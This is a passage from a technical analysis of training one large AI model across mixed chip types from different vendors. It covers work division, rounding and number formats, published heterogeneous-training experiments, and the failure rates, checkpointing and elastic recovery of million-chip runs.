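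The two network shapes therefore favour different ways of dividing a model. Expert parallelism sends tokens to chips all over the group, which suits switches, and AWS describes its all-to-all design as optimized for mixture-of-experts models. A ring all-reduce suits a torus, because each chip sends only to its neighbour and the links in a torus form rings. Google can also make its torus very large, with 9,600 chips in one superpod, 133 times as many as in a Rubin rack.

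AXLearn's rules reflect this difference. On H100s, it splits each matrix among the eight GPUs in a server and uses fully sharded data parallelism between servers. On an older TPU, the v5e, it uses fully sharded data parallelism within each block of connected chips and plain data parallelism between blocks.

Memory is a fairly minor obstacle. By the same formula as before, the training state of a model the size of Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about 195 Rubins (three racks), 260 TPU 8ts (3 percent of a superpod) or 360 Trainium3s (three UltraServers).

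But memory does affect speed. When Meta trained a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the MI350X, with 288 GB of memory, could keep all the intermediate results from the forward pass and processed 96 examples per second. The B200, with 180 GB, had to discard many of those results and recalculate them during the backward pass, so it processed only 72.

Dividing one copy of a model among different chips would require accounting for all of this at once. In *TANGRAM*, Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) counted the possible ways to divide a 40-layer model among 512 GPUs, and found that using two types of GPU instead of one multiplied the number by 10<sup>13</sup>. Their software makes the problem manageable by sorting the GPUs into uniform "islands" and planning each island separately.

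With data parallelism between companies, each copy of the model could stay on one type of chip, and engineers could divide it in whatever way suits that chip. One site might then split a matrix of gradients into eight pieces and another into 512, so software would have to rearrange the pieces before adding them up. This is tedious to program but not difficult in principle.

### Rounding and the order of addition

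Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. BF16, the most common 16-bit format for training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1 and 1:

- From left to right, 256 + 1 is 257, which BF16 can't represent. The usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again.
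- If the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

A chip that rounded ties upwards would get 260 when adding from left to right. In practice, chips keep running totals in a more precise format, usually with 32 bits, so the errors are far smaller than in this example, but they don't disappear. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for each number in the result, in an order that depends on the kernel and the chip. The order in an all-reduce also depends on how many chips take part and how they are connected.

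The number formats also differ. In 4-bit formats, each group of neighbouring values shares a scale. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, while MXFP4, which Trainium3 supports, uses groups of 32, so the same parameters can end up as different values. The MI350X has no hardware for TF32, a format Nvidia's GPUs support, so it replaces each TF32 matrix multiplication with three in BF16. This was the main reason one of Meta's models ran on the MI350X at only 82 percent of the B200's speed.

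The firms could agree to use BF16 everywhere, but both Rubin and Trainium3 have about four times the peak speed at 8 bits. Training would be faster if each site used its own low-precision format and the firms accepted slightly different gradients.

The evidence suggests that such rounding differences do little harm. Meta has trained tens of models on both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the final losses differed by no more than 0.3 percent. That isn't negligible, since it is about as large as the penalty for DiLoCo with four learners. But some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. Meta did not mix the chips within a run. In a mixed run, the rounding errors would add a little noise to gradients that are already noisy.

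Lockstep training with data parallelism depends on all copies of the model staying identical, and ordinarily nothing checks that they do. Even if a GPU and a TPU receive the same average gradient, their optimizers may round the update differently, and the copies could drift apart over a million steps. The firms could prevent this by having one type of chip calculate each update and send the new parameters to the others, or by periodically copying the parameters from one site to the rest.

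Different rounding also makes faulty chips harder to find. A defective chip can produce wrong numbers without crashing, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta looks for it by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. If they differ, all the GPUs in the server do the same calculation, and the one whose result differs from the rest is faulty. This works because healthy chips of the same type give identical results. A GPU and a TPU normally give slightly different results, so each site would have to do these checks among its own chips.

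### When sites exchange only parameters

Some of these difficulties disappear in low-communication training. Each exchange resets the learners to the same parameters, so rounding can't make them drift apart for long, and training on different data makes them drift much further than rounding does. The sites also don't need a common all-reduce, because they can send their parameters as files in an agreed format to a synchronizer like Decoupled DiLoCo's.

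Differences in speed also matter less with Decoupled DiLoCo, because nobody has to set each site's share of the batch in advance. In lockstep training, a site whose share is 10 percent too large for its speed makes every step about 10 percent longer for all sites. Setting the shares correctly requires measuring each site's speed in practice, then again after every major software update.

Exchanging updates between sites less often doesn't reduce the software work. Each type of chip still needs a fast, correct version of the training program, and engineers have to test every change to the model on all the chip types. A site can't contribute useful updates until its version works.

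Errors that affect only one type of chip also remain, and they can be confusing. Anthropic's postmortem describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another was a configuration error on TPU servers that corrupted answers from three models. The third came from a bug in XLA's compiler for TPUs, in an operation that finds the most likely next tokens, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic wrote that the causes were hard to find because each fault "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

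These faults occurred while Anthropic was serving models to users, who notice bad answers. In a training run, a similar fault at the TPU sites would feed slightly wrong updates into the shared model, and the other sites would build on them. To detect this, the firms could have every site calculate the loss of the same parameters on the same text after each exchange. The results should agree almost exactly, so a larger gap would point to a fault in the forward pass on one type of chip. This test would not detect faults in the backward pass or the optimizer, so the firms would also have to compare gradients for the same batch.

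## Has one model been trained on different chips at the same time?

Researchers have trained single models on different chips at the same time, but mostly in small or short runs. They have done so on Nvidia and AMD GPUs together, on two generations of Google's TPUs, and on four kinds of chip from different vendors. The largest of these runs used 2,432 chips. None combined GPUs with TPUs or Trainium chips, as a pool of America's leading firms would need to do.

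### Dividing the work by speed

Suppose fleet A can process 3 million tokens per second and fleet B 1 million, and they share a batch of 12 million tokens using data parallelism. If each takes 6 million tokens, A finishes in 2 seconds and B in 6, so every step takes 6 seconds. A alone would process the whole batch in 4 seconds, so adding B slows training. With equal shares, the two fleets together are twice as fast as the slower one, so B helps only if it is more than half as fast as A.

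The remedy is to give each fleet a share in proportion to its speed:

*fleet's share = batch size × fleet's speed ÷ combined speed of all fleets*

A then gets 9 million tokens and B gets 3 million. Both finish in 3 seconds, and the run processes 4 million tokens per second, the sum of their separate speeds. The software also has to weight the gradients by token count. If A's average gradient for some parameter is 4 and B's is 2, the correct average is 3.5 rather than the unweighted 3, because A's figure covers three times as many tokens.

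In pipeline parallelism, the fleets divide the layers instead of the batch. If the model has 40 layers and each fleet takes 20, A can process 6 million tokens per second but B only 2 million, so the pipeline runs at B's speed. With 30 layers on A and 10 on B, both can process 4 million. This matches the speed of the divided batch, apart from idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. But layers are a coarse unit, since moving one layer between two 16-layer stages changes the work of each by about 6 percent. The faster fleet also needs enough memory for its extra layers.

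Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Hetu v2*, measured a case very close to this example. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on two types of Nvidia GPU, the H800 and the H20. With Nvidia's Megatron library, each training step took 9.54 seconds on 16 H800s and 30.34 seconds on 16 H20s, about three times as long. The table shows the results of adding H20s to the 16 H800s. Megatron divides the work equally, while HexiScale and the researchers' own system, Hetu v2, can divide it unevenly.

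| GPUs | Megatron | HexiScale | Hetu v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H800 | 9.54 s | 10.82 s | 9.82 s |
| 16 H800 + 16 H20 | 14.46 s | 8.92 s | 7.10 s |
| 16 H800 + 24 H20 | 12.33 s | 8.97 s | 6.73 s |
| 16 H800 + 32 H20 | 10.45 s | 8.06 s | 6.05 s |

When every GPU got an equal share of the work, adding 16 GPUs made each step 52 percent longer, and with 32 added the run was still slower than on the H800s alone. With Hetu v2, adding the first 16 shortened each step by about a quarter, as the example predicts. The pattern was the same for a model with 70 billion parameters. On 16 GPUs of each type, each step took 34.14 seconds with Megatron and 19.13 seconds with Hetu v2.

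HexiScale gained less from the extra GPUs. The Hetu v2 researchers say its design makes more complex pipeline schedules hard to support, and that it uses broadcasts where more selective transfers would do. *HexiScale*, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues, compares the system with different baselines. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it was 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast as earlier systems for mixed GPUs. It also performed about as well as leading conventional systems did on uniform GPUs with the same total peak speed.

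To choose each GPU's share of the work, Hetu v2 times each kind of operation on each type of GPU and uses the results to predict how long different plans would take. This takes little effort compared with porting the model, and it only has to be repeated when the hardware or the operations change. However, all the GPUs in these tests came from Nvidia, so they could already exchange data through the same library.

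### Connecting AMD and Nvidia GPUs

*HetCCL* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a bridge between Nvidia's and AMD's communication libraries, NCCL and RCCL. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory without passing the data through the server's CPU. Each GPU reserves some memory using its own vendor's software and registers it with the network card. The cards can then move data between the two GPUs regardless of who made them. Both vendors' GPUs also store numbers in the same layout, so the data doesn't need to be converted.

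HetCCL uses the chip vendors' own libraries for most of an all-reduce. NCCL combines the numbers from the Nvidia GPUs, RCCL combines those from the AMD GPUs, and HetCCL coordinates the exchange between the two groups. Existing training programs need no changes, because HetCCL intercepts the calls they would normally make to NCCL or RCCL. In tests with 1 GB of data, a mixed group of GPUs communicated about as fast as the slower of the two libraries did on its own.

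Kim and colleagues then trained four models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia and eight AMD GPUs in four servers. They used data parallelism across both vendors' GPUs and gave the faster GPUs more data. Training on all 16 GPUs together was up to 1.48 times as fast as training on the Nvidia GPUs alone and up to 2.97 times as fast as training on the AMD GPUs alone.

Kim and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the speed of the mixed run by the combined speed of separate Nvidia and AMD runs. This is a useful baseline for a pool because it shows how much of the hardware's separate capacity remains when the fleets are combined. Efficiency was about 90 percent on average and 97 percent at best. Fully sharded data parallelism was about as efficient as a version that shards only the optimizer's state. Speed nearly doubled when they went from eight GPUs to 16, but that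 is little evidence of how training would scale to thousands of GPUs.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) at the company Zettabyte AI reached up to 98 percent in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, but relative to a different baseline. They connected one server with eight Nvidia H200s to another with eight AMD MI325Xs. Each copy of the model ran as a two-stage pipeline, with one stage on an AMD GPU and the other on an Nvidia GPU. For Llama 8B, the AMD GPU took 15 layers and the Nvidia GPU took 17. For Qwen2-7B, a Chinese model with 28 layers, the AMD GPU took 12 and the Nvidia GPU took 16.

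The mixed run reached 98.2 percent of the Nvidia server's throughput for Llama and 94.4 percent for Qwen. These figures are presumably for throughput per GPU, which Hu and colleagues say they set out to maximize, although they do not label the results that way. The mixed run used 16 GPUs and the Nvidia server had eight, so if the figures were for total throughput, adding the second server would have slowed training.

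Even per GPU, the 98 percent figure is high mostly because the two chips were so similar. The AMD server alone was only 0.9 percent slower than the mixture for Llama and about 2 percent slower for Qwen. The mixture reached about 99.5 percent of the two servers' average speed for Llama and 98 percent for Qwen. Mixing the chips therefore slowed training very little, but the test doesn't show what would happen with chips that differ by a factor of three.

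Hu and colleagues kept each all-reduce among GPUs from one vendor because their software's performance was hard to predict when both vendors' GPUs took part. A pipeline needs only simple transfers from one GPU to another. Training still often hung during development and took extensive debugging to stabilize. Libraries with similar-looking functions did not necessarily work together.

### Four types of chip in one run

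Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, ran much larger tests at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four types of chip, which they call A to D without naming the makers. The table compares each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The last column shows how fast 256 chips of each type trained the model on their own.

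| Chip | Peak speed relative to A100 | Memory | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 | 64 GB | 143.7 |
| C | Below 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 | 32 GB | 99.5 |

Chip D had by far the highest peak speed but was slower in practice than A and B. It had too little memory for this model, so it had to keep moving data to and from the server's main memory and split each matrix among eight chips. Dividing the work by peak speed would have given D far too much.

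H2 uses only one type of chip in each pipeline stage, so any all-reduce stays within one vendor's library, and only activations and their gradients pass between chips of different types. A planning program sets how many layers each stage gets, how its matrices are divided, and whether its chips keep intermediate results in memory or recalculate them later. The planner found a configuration for 1,024 chips of four types in 5.5 seconds, so searching the possible combinations was practical at this scale.

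It puts the chips with the most memory at the start of the pipeline. In the usual schedule, the first of four stages holds the intermediate results of about four micro-batches while it waits for the first one to come back through the model. The last stage can start the backward pass immediately, so it holds the results of only one. A chip with little memory can therefore work efficiently near the end of the pipeline, even if it would struggle to train the whole model.

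Tang and colleagues also compared the speed of mixed runs with the combined speed of the separate fleets. A mixed run on 768 chips of types A, B and C reached 109 percent of the combined speed, and one on 1,024 chips of all four types reached 104 percent. The best result in any of their tests was 116 percent.

A mixed run can outperform the separate runs combined because the separate runs were inefficient. On its own, chip B had to recalculate intermediate results to save memory. In a mixed run, chip A could handle the early stages and chip B the later ones, where recalculation was unnecessary. Joining different chips still added overhead, but better use of memory outweighed it. Chips with plenty of memory for every stage would gain much less from mixing.

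The results above 100 percent also depended on larger batches. Each separate run used batches of 2 million tokens, while the mixed runs used 6 million with three chip types and 8 million with four. When Tang and colleagues kept the batch at 2 million, efficiency fell to 90 percent with three types and 77 percent with four.

Most of that drop probably comes from pipeline stages sitting idle. With *p* equally fast stages and *b* micro-batches, a step takes as long as *b* + *p* − 1 micro-batches would take on one stage, and each stage is idle for *p* − 1 of them. In a pipeline with 32 stages and 128 micro-batches, each stage would be idle 19 percent of the time, but only 7 percent if the batch were three times as large. A pool of frontier campuses might already be using the largest batch that helps training, in which case it could not avoid this loss by enlarging the batch whenever another fleet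 joined.

In tests with 384 A chips and 1,024 B chips, dividing the layers evenly made each step 26 percent longer. Sending data through the servers' CPUs instead of using RDMA made each step only 10 percent longer, even though RDMA had cut the average delay of individual messages by about 90 percent. The effect was limited because the chips were computing while most of the messages travelled.

H2's largest run combined 384 chips of type A with 2,048 of type B. Judging by their separate speeds, these 2,432 chips could do about as much training arithmetic per second as 550 of the H100s in Apple's AXLearn test. The run is still the strongest evidence that software can coordinate a large number of different chips. But the chips in H2's clusters communicated over a network without oversubscription, and a pipeline between distant campuses would have to send activations over much slower links.

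### One yardstick for speed

The headline figures use different baselines, but most can be converted into a share of the total speed the fleets reach when each runs alone. Hetu v2 took 9.82 seconds on 16 H800s alone and 30.09 seconds on 16 H20s alone. If those speeds added up, the mixture would take 7.40 seconds, and it took 7.10. The same calculation gives 8.22 seconds for HexiScale, which took 8.92.

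| System | Chips | Parameters | How the types share work | Share of combined speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hetu v2 | 16 H800 + 16 H20 | 32 billion | Uneven division | 104% |
| HexiScale, in the same test | 16 H800 + 16 H20 | 32 billion | Uneven division | 92% |
| HetCCL | 8 Nvidia + 8 AMD | 0.125 to 3 billion | Data parallelism | About 90%, at best 97% |
| Zettabyte | 8 H200 + 8 MI325X | 7 to 8 billion | Pipeline | 98% to 99.5%, if results are per GPU |
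| H2, same batch | 768 or 1,024 of three or four types | 100 billion | Pipeline | 90% or 77% |
| H2, larger batch | 768 or 1,024 of three or four types | 100 billion | Pipeline | 109% or 104% |

A well-balanced mixed run usually keeps at least 90 percent of the speed the chips reach separately. The worst result, 77 percent, comes from spreading a small batch over four fleets, which would reduce efficiency even if the chips were identical. However, HetCCL is the only system in the table that definitely ran an all-reduce across vendors, and its largest model had 3 billion parameters. Rival firms would probably want this kind of data parallelism, because each site can keep a complete copy of the model on its own type of chip.

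### Does the model learn as well?

The direct evidence on quality comes from very short runs. Zettabyte's mixed run had almost the same loss curve as its single-vendor runs over 500 steps. HetCCL's test trained a model of about a billion parameters for 1,000 steps, and the final losses on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and a mix of the two differed by less than 0.7 percent.

Kim and colleagues consider this acceptable because a single BF16 number can have a rounding error of about that size. This argument is weak because the loss is an average over many predictions, so most rounding errors should cancel out. A real difference of 0.7 percent would be more than twice the penalty for DiLoCo with four learners. The curves nearly overlap and show no sign of a serious problem, but 1,000 steps are too few to detect a small error that accumulates over a million steps.

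Tang and colleagues checked their four types of chip before mixing them. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each type and compared the loss at every step with the loss on an A100. The average difference was between 0.4 and 0.6 percent for chips A, B and C, and 1.2 percent for D, all below their limit of 1.5 percent. They reported only speed for the mixed runs.

Agora, the 40-day internet run, lasted much longer and did not require identical chips. But its machines averaged their parameters only occasionally, so its good result is better evidence for loosely coupled training than for training in lockstep.

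### Two TPU generations with Decoupled DiLoCo

Google tested a loosely coupled mix of chips under more controlled conditions. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, eight learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens. Four learners used TPUv5p chips and four used another type of TPU. The second type is unclear because the paper lists it as the TPUv5e in the text but as the TPUv6e in the caption of the results table.

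Google gave the learners different numbers of chips to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learner was then 18 percent slower than the fastest, and Google added another 10 percent of artificial variation. It compared three rules for when the central synchronizer should combine the learners' updates.

| Rule | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
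| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, then allow a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Goodput is the share of chip time spent on useful training steps. It was lower when the synchronizer waited for every learner, because the faster learners were idle for part of each round. Requiring only one learner's update removed the wait, but the shared model then usually followed a single learner's update instead of an average of several, which reduced its quality. Quality recovered when the synchronizer allowed time for the other learners' updates to arrive.

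The small differences between the first and third rules are probably noise. With the grace window, the score fell from 19.3 to 12.2 on MMMU, an image test, but rose from 48.1 to 50.6 on a document-reading test. The large drop without the window is much clearer, since the average fell on both text and images.

The comparison may overstate the grace window's advantage over ordinary load balancing. A synchronous run could have recovered some of the lost 16 percent by giving slower learners less work per step. But that would not have prevented delays from unpredictable changes in speed during the run, whereas the grace window handles both these changes and slower learners.

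Much larger differences in speed would still require some balancing of the workload. In Google's published algorithm, a learner overwrites its copy of a fragment whenever a new version arrives, apparently even if its own update was too late to be included. In that case, it loses its recent work on that fragment. A learner that took three times as long per step as the others would often send its updates too late. The firms could avoid this by giving slower sites smaller batches, so that all sites take about the same time per step.

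Google's test avoided most of the software problems of mixing chips because both types of TPU use the XLA compiler and one company controlled all the code. The test shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can handle moderate differences in speed, and H2 shows that chips with separate software can work together. No experiment described here used Decoupled DiLoCo on chips with separate software.

### Adding TPUs and Trainium

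HetCCL would be difficult to extend to TPUs. It works partly because AMD based its communication library, RCCL, on Nvidia's, so the two have a similar structure and almost the same functions. On TPUs, XLA builds the communication into the training program, so there is no equivalent library whose calls HetCCL could intercept. Trainium also has its own communication code. Kim and colleagues designed HetCCL so that programmers could add other accelerators, but they tested it only on Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

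But the firms may not need such a fast bridge. If each site first combined its own gradients, only the totals would have to pass between different types of chip, and the servers' CPUs could send them. Suppose a site has 80,000 chips in 10,000 servers and trains a model the size of Kimi K3, with a gradient of 5.6 TB. If the servers divide the total equally, each sends 0.56 GB per step. At 10 GB/s per server, that takes about 0.06 seconds, plus the time to copy the data between the chips and main memory.

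This would avoid direct transfers between a GPU and a TPU, but engineers would still have to agree on a number format, match up gradients that the sites had divided differently, and keep the copies of the model identical. Those are ordinary software problems, and H2's engineers solved similar ones for four types of chip. A short lockstep run on a few hundred GPUs and TPUs would be a cheap test of whether the same approach works for the chips the American firms own.

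## How often would a run on a million chips fail?

At the rates reported for recent large clusters, a run on a million chips would have a hardware failure every two to five minutes. In lockstep training, one broken chip can stop all the others, so a run fails more often the more chips it uses. A test on a few hundred GPUs and TPUs would reveal little about these failures, because a single chip rarely breaks.

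### From one chip to a million

If chips fail independently of each other, the average time between failures follows from a simple rule:

*time between failures for the run = time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips*

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* applies this rule to simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. A run on 150,000 such chips would have a failure every 3.5 minutes, and a run on 1.2 million would have one every 26 seconds. In the larger run, a 20-second training step would have a 47 percent chance of finishing before the next failure.

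*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for firmware updates and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected and occurred about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, faulty GPU memory 72, and software bugs 54. The GPUs ran for a combined 2,422 years, or 5.8 GPU-years per unexpected interruption. At that rate, a run on a million GPUs would fail about once every three minutes.

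Newer figures differ by a factor of almost three, even within one paper. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per day for every 1,000 servers, or one per 9.5 GPU-years if each server has eight GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 50 minutes, but the paper gives a figure of one every 18 minutes, or one per 3.4 GPU-years. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an older and far worse figure from Meta, where jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours on average.

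| Cluster | Reported failures | Chip-years per failure | Time between failures with a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024 GPUs | One every 7.9 hours | 0.9 | 29 seconds |
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 5.8 | 3.0 minutes |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 9.5 | 5.0 minutes |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 3.4 | 1.8 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 4.5 | 2.3 minutes |

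The assumption of one failure per chip per year is therefore three to ten times the recent figures. Google chose its values arbitrarily rather than fitting them to production data. The 1,024-GPU jobs failed at about the assumed rate, so the assumption is pessimistic but not absurd.

Failure counts are also easy to misread. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a ByteDance system running on 9,600 GPUs for three months detected 38,236 explicit failures and spent 97 percent of its time on effective training. The count probably covers many jobs, because a single run with that many failures would have failed every 3.4 minutes and lost only six seconds each time.

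### Checkpoints

The standard protection against failures is to save the run's state at regular intervals. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the training data. After a failure, the chips load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps taken since it was saved.

Saving often takes up time, but saving rarely means repeating more work. If each save stops training for a time *δ*, the interval between saves is *T*, and the run fails every *M* on average, then

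*share of time lost ≈ δ ÷ T + T ÷ 2M*

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young-Daly formula:

*best interval = √(2δM)*

On Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds during the main part of pretraining, and a run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 18 × 202,320), or about 2,700 seconds (45 minutes). Saves and repeated work would then take up 1.3 percent of the time. The operators actually saved every 134 minutes, which raised the share to 2.2 percent.

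With a failure every three minutes, the same formula gives an interval of 81 seconds and a loss of 44 percent. The formula is only a rough guide when failures are this frequent, and it leaves out restart time. Lablup's runs took 33 minutes on average to load their checkpoints and data, and a million-chip run would have about ten more failures in that time.

Saving and loading can be much faster. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes training at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, where a checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model takes up 232 GB. Saving it directly to storage stopped training for 23.6 seconds. Copying it to the servers' main memory first, then writing it to storage in the background, reduced the pause to 5.4 seconds. The first version of this method crashed the job because the background traffic competed with training for the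 network. Even with 5.4-second saves, a run that failed every three minutes would lose 24 percent of its time to saving and repeated work. Reloading takes about a minute at Argonne, so it would take up another third of the run's time.

In its first Gemini runs, Google avoided most reloading from storage. After a failure, it restored the lost state from another copy of the model in the chips' memory.

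### Spare chips

A run also needs spare servers to replace any that break. Lablup kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and Foreman describes reserving 522 servers to train on 512. The spares sit idle until another server breaks.

TPUs need more planning, because their network links each chip to fixed neighbours. On early TPUs, a job for 128 chips had to find 128 idle chips next to each other. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google solved this with optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between fibres. The switches can join any healthy blocks of 64 chips into one network. A pod of Ironwood chips, a recent TPU generation, has 144 such blocks. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 blocks, or 11 percent of the pod, as spares. One faulty chip makes its whole block unsuitable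 for such a job, so Google Cloud tries to maximize the number of fully healthy blocks.

Spares shorten only the search for a replacement, which took Meta up to five minutes without them. Setting up the communication library took Meta about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. In total, recovery took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 percent of the time, and repeating steps reduces that further.

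### Continuing with fewer chips

Elastic training avoids restarting the whole run. When a chip fails, the software removes the group of chips that contains it, and the other groups continue with a smaller batch until that group returns.

Meta tested this on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. It divided them into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, and each group held a full copy of a model with several trillion parameters. When the engineers shut down one group, the other 11 were soon training at the same speed per GPU as before.

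To rejoin, a group copies the current parameters and optimizer state from the healthy groups while they compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, receives the same total as the others and makes the same update. All copies of the model are then identical again, and the healthy groups have not repeated any work.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise effective training time from 44 to 80 percent if each failure stops the run for three minutes. The stalls in the test were longer, at about three minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it returned. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this to a software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use. They found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test at full scale. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives 72 percent.

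Google's elastic system recovers faster. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google lost tens of seconds per interruption, compared with ten minutes or more without elasticity, and kept about 97 percent of its throughput while the failed chips recovered. The run spent 6.6 percent of its time not computing, about half of it on elastic reconfigurations and the rest on rare cases in which elasticity failed. Jouppi and colleagues put the goodput of the smaller Gemini 1.0 run at 97 percent, so the larger run lost about twice as much of its time even with elastic training.

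Whether lockstep training can work on a million chips depends on how long each failure stalls it. If failures come every three minutes, a three-minute stall leaves no time for training, while a 20-second stall takes up 11 percent of the time. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* promises near-linear scaling to a million TPU 8t chips in one cluster and sets a target of over 97 percent goodput. If these chips fail as often as the GPUs in Llama 3's run, a run on a million of them could lose no more than about five seconds per failure and still meet that target.

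Elastic training also changes how much data the model processes in each step, which could affect learning. Meta tested this by training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 256 GPUs. Removing groups made the loss fluctuate, but it returned to the level of an undisturbed run. Reducing the learning rate while groups were missing smoothed the fluctuations. The models were small, and Meta questions whether the result would hold for a full-size run.

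### Separate learners

Elastic lockstep training still briefly stops every chip whenever one fails. With Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's low-communication method, a failure stops only the learner that contains the broken chip. Google simulated the goodput of both approaches, assuming one failure per chip per year and reconfiguration times of tens of seconds.

| Chips | Time between failures | Lockstep, not elastic | Lockstep, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
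|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 1.8 minutes | 57% | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

When a 1.2-million-chip run is split into eight learners, each learner has 150,000 chips and fails every 3.5 minutes, while the whole run has a failure every 26 seconds. Each learner's goodput is 88 percent, the same as for an elastic lockstep run on 150,000 chips. Google describes the simulated run as having zero downtime because at least one learner was always training, but 12 percent of the chip time was still lost.

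Douillard's announcement compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the result for lockstep training without elasticity. The fairer baseline is 58 percent, because Google had already used elastic training for Gemini 2.5. Even 27 percent is high for training without elasticity, because it implies a loss of only about 70 seconds per failure. If each restart took ten minutes, as Meta's did, a run that failed every 26 seconds would make almost no progress.

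The simulated chips also fail more often than real ones have in recent large runs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a million real chips would fail about as often as 173,000 simulated ones. At the rate Meta gives for 100,000 GPUs, they would fail about as often as 290,000 simulated ones. The first two rows of the table are therefore the best guide to a real million-chip run. They suggest goodput of 80 to 88 percent with elastic lockstep training and 96 to 98 percent with eight learners.

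In the milder of those two cases, eight learners would get about 11 percent more useful training time than elastic lockstep training, and four learners about 9 percent more. In the experiments on small models, separating the learners required at least that much extra compute. Less efficient learning could therefore cancel the gain from isolating failures, unless the extra compute needed is proportionally smaller for larger models or failures are more frequent than in Llama 3's run.

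Google trained real models under simulated chip failures, but used only thousands of chips. Software decided when an imaginary chip failed and reduced the real batch in proportion. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners, failures at the 1.2-million-chip rate did not change the average text score of 69.8 and lowered the image score from 58.8 to 58.6. This is good evidence that the learning method tolerates frequent interruptions, but much weaker evidence that the software could coordinate a million physical chips, which can fail in ways the simulation omits.

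### Slow chips

A chip that slows down can do more damage than one that stops, because it may not report an error. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59 percent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such stragglers, and those jobs took 35 percent longer on average. It also cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which stragglers wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU hours, mainly because the software had divided the work unevenly. Network congestion can also slow a run. *MCCL* (2026) reports that each episode lasts 72 minutes on average, or thousands of training steps.

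Meta finds slow GPUs by adding up the time each one spends exchanging data with the others. The slowest GPU has the lowest total because it joins last and doesn't have to wait. When a run stops completely, Meta's software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, the software identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

Detecting failures quickly matters more as a run grows. In May 2026, a training job at Argonne stopped without any error message. Monitoring software waited 30 minutes before it ended the job, replaced a server and restarted. The same delay on a million chips would waste 500,000 chip-hours. Meta's elastic system waits 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step.

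### Wrong numbers

Silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong numbers without crashing, is rarer but harder to deal with. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) says the heavy load of training can activate defects that factory tests miss. Google expected such an event every week or two during its first Gemini runs, and Meta attributed six of Llama 3's training interruptions to it. At Llama 3's per-chip rate, a run on a million chips would have one every three and a half hours, counting only the cases Meta detected.

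Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from corruption and other numerical errors. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

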